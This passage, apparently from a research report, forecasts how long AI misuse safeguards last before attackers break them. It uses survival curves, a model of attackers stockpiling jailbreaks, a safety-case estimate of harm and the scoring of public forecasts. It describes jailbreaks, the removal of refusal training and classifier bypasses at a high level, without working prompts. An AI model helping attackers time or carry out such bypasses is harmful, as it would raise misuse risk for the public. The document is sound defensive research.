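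Each kind of misuse also needs its own starting hazard. In an example from Davies, biological misuse took about 5 hours to unlock, roughly 30 times as long as the 10 minutes for other harmful content.

Tests with few queries can miss failures that appear once millions of people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then use the highest of those probabilities to forecast how the model will behave over far more queries. This could help a developer use test results to estimate the risk of a full release. The forecast still needs assumption C, because attackers will invent kinds of query that the test didn't include.

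### Combining the records of several safeguards

A forecaster with records of similar classifiers can estimate the survival curve directly. Suppose attackers broke three classifiers after 2, 5 and 9 months, the developer withdrew a fourth after 4 months while it was still unbroken, and a fifth remains unbroken after 12 months.

The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier curve, multiplies the shares of classifiers under observation that survived each break. Four of five survived the break at month 2, which gives 80%. By month 5 only three were under observation, and two of them survived, so the curve falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. At month 9 one of two survived, and the curve falls to 27%. The median is therefore 9 months, whereas leaving out the two unbroken classifiers would have given 5 months.

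Researchers already use these methods on language models, but over much shorter periods. *Time-To-Inconsistency* measures survival in turns of a hostile conversation, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows AI agents for up to 20 steps, so neither can provide a monthly hazard rate.

Mixing strong and weak safeguards can make the hazard seem to fall even when no individual safeguard becomes harder to break. Suppose half the safeguards in a group have a constant hazard of 20% a month and the other half 2%. The group's average hazard starts at 11% but falls to 3.9% after a year, because most of the weak safeguards have failed and dropped out.

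*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns about the same mistake in research on how long AI agents can work without failing. Some researchers had concluded that an agent's hazard declines as a task goes on, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a classifier becomes less likely to fail as it ages just because old classifiers as a group rarely fail.

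### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

So far the forecast has assumed that attackers use a jailbreak when they find it. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* explains why they might wait. Using a jailbreak gives the developer a chance to notice and block it. A jailbreak saved for a more capable model may be worth more, provided it still works.

Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which half of such jailbreaks would have stopped working, and let *τ* be the time in which models' capabilities double. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of using it after Δ months is

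2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The second is its value if it does, which the post assumes grows by one unit with each doubling of capability. The attacker should wait until the percentage gain from one more month no longer exceeds the percentage loss. That happens when 1/(*τ* + Δ) = ln 2/*h*, so the best wait is

Δ = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*,

or zero if this is negative.

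The post sets *τ* to 4.3 months, the evaluation group METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete. If the jailbreak's half-life is 12 months, waiting about 13 months to use it maximizes its expected value. The jailbreak would have a 47% chance of still working but would be worth about four times as much, so waiting raises its expected value by about 90%. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would lengthen the best wait to 13.7 months.

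A jailbreak with a half-life below about 3 months is worth using immediately, so fast repairs also discourage attackers from stockpiling jailbreaks.

If attackers do save jailbreaks, a forecast based on attacks seen so far will be too optimistic. Suppose public reports suggest a hazard of 5% a month, but attackers keep half their discoveries secret. The true hazard is then 10%, and the median in the worked example falls from 7.1 months to 4.6. The breaks may also cluster when a much stronger model appears. Paid red-teamers have less reason to keep jailbreaks secret, so their results should be less affected, although a bounty participant could decide that a jailbreak is worth more than the prize.

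The 13-month figure depends heavily on the assumption that the jailbreak's value grows linearly. If the value doubled every 4.3 months instead, it would always grow faster than the chance of failure, and the attacker would never use the jailbreak. If the value stopped growing, perhaps because today's model can already write a good enough phishing email, the attacker should use the jailbreak now. The post acknowledges that the linear assumption could be wrong in either direction.

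Other attackers make waiting riskier too. The post counts discovery by others among the reasons a jailbreak stops working, but treats the half-life as fixed. Suppose the 12-month half-life excludes rivals, and the risk of a rival finding the jailbreak and using it up would alone give it a half-life of 6 months. The combined half-life is then 4 months, and the best wait drops from 13 months to about 1.5 months. As more attackers discover the same technique, each has more reason to use it first.

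The model also leaves out a criminal's immediate need for money and the option of using a jailbreak rarely while keeping most of its value. The post calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. A forecaster could run the example with starting hazards of both 5% and 10%, and should treat the 13-month figure as an illustration.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

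A survival curve gives the chance of a break but not the harm that would follow. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate both. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

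Experts first write a set of harmful requests that someone misusing the system would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed after each hour of work. Testers keep their accounts throughout, but each time the system would have banned an account, the developer adds the time a separate team needed to get a new one. The combined results give *E*(*r*), the time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.

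The next step adds that time to the novice's project. If a novice with an unguarded model makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Clymer and colleagues assume that

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*),

where *p* is the chance of success after a given time, with safeguards (post) and without them (pre). In words, the novice reaches the same chance of success but takes longer. The safeguards prevent harm because some people give up before then.

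As an invented example, suppose a project needs 60 requests at two a day, and getting past the safeguards adds 45 days, so the project takes 75 days instead of 30. Each year 20 people try, of whom 40% would persist for 30 days and 8% for 75, and one in ten of those who finish succeeds. The expected number of successes is then 0.8 a year with an unguarded model and 0.16 with the safeguards. If people without any AI model would succeed 0.02 times a year, the guarded model adds 0.14. The developer multiplies this by the damage from each success to get the added risk, then compares it with a limit chosen in advance.

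If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra 45 days shrink to almost nothing. The expected number of successes then climbs towards 0.8 a year, but not immediately, because novices still need time for the rest of the project. In a simulation with example settings, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. The developer in their example promises to correct the problem within one month, which would be soon enough, though Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary.

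The developer continues red-teaming after release to keep the estimate current. The testers look for new jailbreaks on social media and may buy them on black markets, as a real novice could. If they predict that risk will cross the limit, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests that a jailbreak bounty could also provide continuous evidence.

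This approach needs a forecast for only the next month, which the developer renews each month. For the invented classifier, the chance of a break is about 5% in the first month. If it survives six months, the chance of a break in the seventh is 14%, so a developer who accepted the risk in January might find it too high in July.

The method works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, because the developer couldn't repair the safeguards in time. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases for future work. Their simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse, although a widely known one might attract more. They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so a developer should be wary of a conclusion that depends on whether 8% or 12% of novices would persist for 75 days.

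### When to revise the forecast

The forecast should be reviewed whenever an event casts doubt on one of its assumptions. A new class of attack undermines assumption A, because the old red-team hours measured resistance to older methods. For example, when UK AISI introduced boundary point jailbreaking in February 2026, developers already using a classifier had good reason to repeat their tests with the new technique.

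A stronger open-weight model affects assumptions C and D. The forecaster should check whether attackers can use it to write better jailbreaks, and can make a rough estimate of this from the capability-gap slope. The forecaster should also check whether the model already provides the help that the classifier blocks, because that would end the classifier's shelf life.

The protected model may also gain abilities, such as reading a cipher that the classifier can't decode, which raises the hazard, or giving much better advice on biology, which raises the harm from a break. Updates to the model's tools or reasoning budget should therefore trigger a review too, even if its name stays the same.

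The last trigger for revising the forecast is a missed repair deadline. Anthropic took 19 days to bring Fable 5 back with a new classifier, so it would have missed a 14-day deadline but met a one-month deadline. If a developer misses a deadline while the model is still available, the forecaster should lengthen the assumed repair time for future breaks as well as the current one.

Secret breaks set off none of these triggers, so the developer also needs a fixed review date. For the hypothetical classifier, a monthly review would match the one-month forecast in the safety case.

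Between triggers, a forecaster can revise the hazard with a simple rule. Treat the starting estimate of 5% as if it came from 20 months of observation with one break. The new estimate is then

(1 + number of new breaks) / (20 + months of new observation).

Suppose the forecast starts with a 5% monthly chance that somebody breaks the classifier, treated as one break in 20 months. After six months without a break, the estimate falls to 1/26, or 3.8%. If somebody breaks the classifier after two months, it rises to 2/22, or 9.1%. The choice of 20 months is a judgement about how much to trust the original estimate. The rule also assumes that the monthly chance stays constant, and months without a break should count only if capable people were trying to break the classifier.

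### Scoring the forecast

Carlini (2024) points out in *You should forecast the future of AI* that people find it hard to remember what they thought was impossible a few years ago. Writing down a probability and a date prevents this. The Brier score then measures the error as the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

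A survival forecast can be scored at several dates. Suppose attackers break the hypothetical classifier in month 8, so that it is unbroken at 3 and 6 months but broken at 12. The growing-hazard forecast gave it an 82%, 59% and 13% chance of surviving to those dates, for an average score of 0.07, where lower is better. The constant-hazard forecast scored 0.13. If the classifier had lasted the full year, the constant-hazard forecast would have scored better, with 0.10 against 0.32. One safeguard is too little evidence to choose between the forecasts, and three dates for the same safeguard don't count as three independent tests.

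With enough forecasts, the forecaster can also check calibration. Of the safeguards given a 60% chance of lasting six months, about 60% should last that long. If testing stops after four months, only predictions for dates up to then can be scored. Somebody therefore has to agree in advance to keep testing, or the forecast may seem to succeed only because nobody checked whether the safeguard still worked.

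The definition of failure can determine whether a forecast scores well or badly. Suppose a forecaster had given Fable 5's safeguards a 90% chance of lasting until the end of June. On 12 June, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a researcher had got past the filters in under 48 hours. The forecast scores a very poor 0.81 if any break counts as failure, but an excellent 0.01 if only a universal jailbreak counts, because Anthropic knew of none on 30 June.

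### Public forecasts about jailbreaks

Public questions about jailbreaks have mostly been about whether anyone will solve the whole problem, not how long a particular safeguard will last. In 2024, David "davidad" Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research funding agency, predicted that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of that year. His prediction led to Manifold's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024), a question on a play-money prediction market. Two weeks before the deadline, traders put the chance at 4%.

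Davidad had cited the defence now called Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues broke on every test case the following year. The market would also have been hard to score. It required three respected experts to declare the problem solved, and its creator, who was betting on yes, could be one of them. Traders argued about whether a model that refused to explain how to grow roses could count as a solution.

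Another market used a question from a set that Carlini wrote. Traders in Manifold's *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* forecast when a leading open-weight model would resist both jailbreaks and prompt injection about as well as ordinary software resists attacks. In September 2025, they gave a 22% chance by January 2026, 51% by January 2027 and 83% by January 2030, though only seven people had traded. A short bypass still defeated Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards in November 2026, so the 51% for January 2027 now looks much too high.

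Security researchers were more cautious about prompt injection. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (2025) surveyed about 20 of them on the worst outcome they expected that year. Most named malicious code or stolen data, and only one mentioned defences. The write-up interprets these answers as an implicit forecast that nobody would have a complete solution in 2025. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues that October fit the forecast, but it can't be scored because it had no stated probability.

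Manifold's question *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* resolved yes on 23 May 2025, more than seven months before its deadline. Anthropic defines this level of danger partly as substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse. The question concerned capability rather than protection, but it shows that an event that would trigger a review can come early.

These questions are too few to establish how accurate forecasters are. The optimistic forecasts about defences have done badly so far, which is a modest reason to shorten an estimate of how long a safeguard will stay effective if that estimate depends on somebody inventing a much better defence.

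### Provisional lifetimes

The ranges below are judgements that combine the evidence for each type of safeguard. Each is meant to include the true lifetime about four times in five, but nobody has tested this. Lifetimes are measured from when the safeguard comes into use, and the ranges assume that attackers care about what it protects. The last row sets a limit for safeguards that keep attackers from using a closed model's abilities, and should be read with the row for the particular safeguard.

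| Safeguard | What counts as failure | Provisional range | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, refusal training or fixed filter on a popular hosted model | Public universal jailbreak | 0 to 3 months | ChatGPT's first safeguards and MetaSecAlign | Moderate, from few cases |
| Refusal training in an open-weight model | Somebody removes or bypasses it | Less than a day | Repeated tests of fine-tuning and simple bypasses | High |
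| Filtered training data in an open-weight model | A competent group with the right data restores the knowledge | Days to weeks | About 17 hours of computing in *Deep Ignorance* | Moderate for small models, low for leading ones |
| Maintained classifier | First universal jailbreak | 2 weeks to 12 months | Bounties, Fable 5's first five weeks and the worked example | Low, mostly judgement |
| Account monitoring | Attackers regularly finish split-up tasks unnoticed | 3 months to 2 years | Benchmarks of detection, but no measured lifetimes | Very low, almost entirely judgement |
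| Identity checks | First unapproved user gets in | Days to 2 years, depending on the number of accounts | The reported Mythos intrusion and the account calculation | Low, mostly judgement |
| Software that isolates an AI agent | Attackers find a practical way round its limits | 3 months to 3 years | Records of ordinary software flaws | Low, because AI now finds flaws faster |
| Encryption of a model's parameters | Practical attack on the encryption method | 10 years or more | MD5 and SHA-1 | Low, because AI may speed up the mathematics |
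| Any safeguard on a closed model's abilities | An equally capable, unprotected open model arrives | 2 to 10 months after the closed model's release | Measured lags between open and closed models | Moderate for hacking, low for biology |
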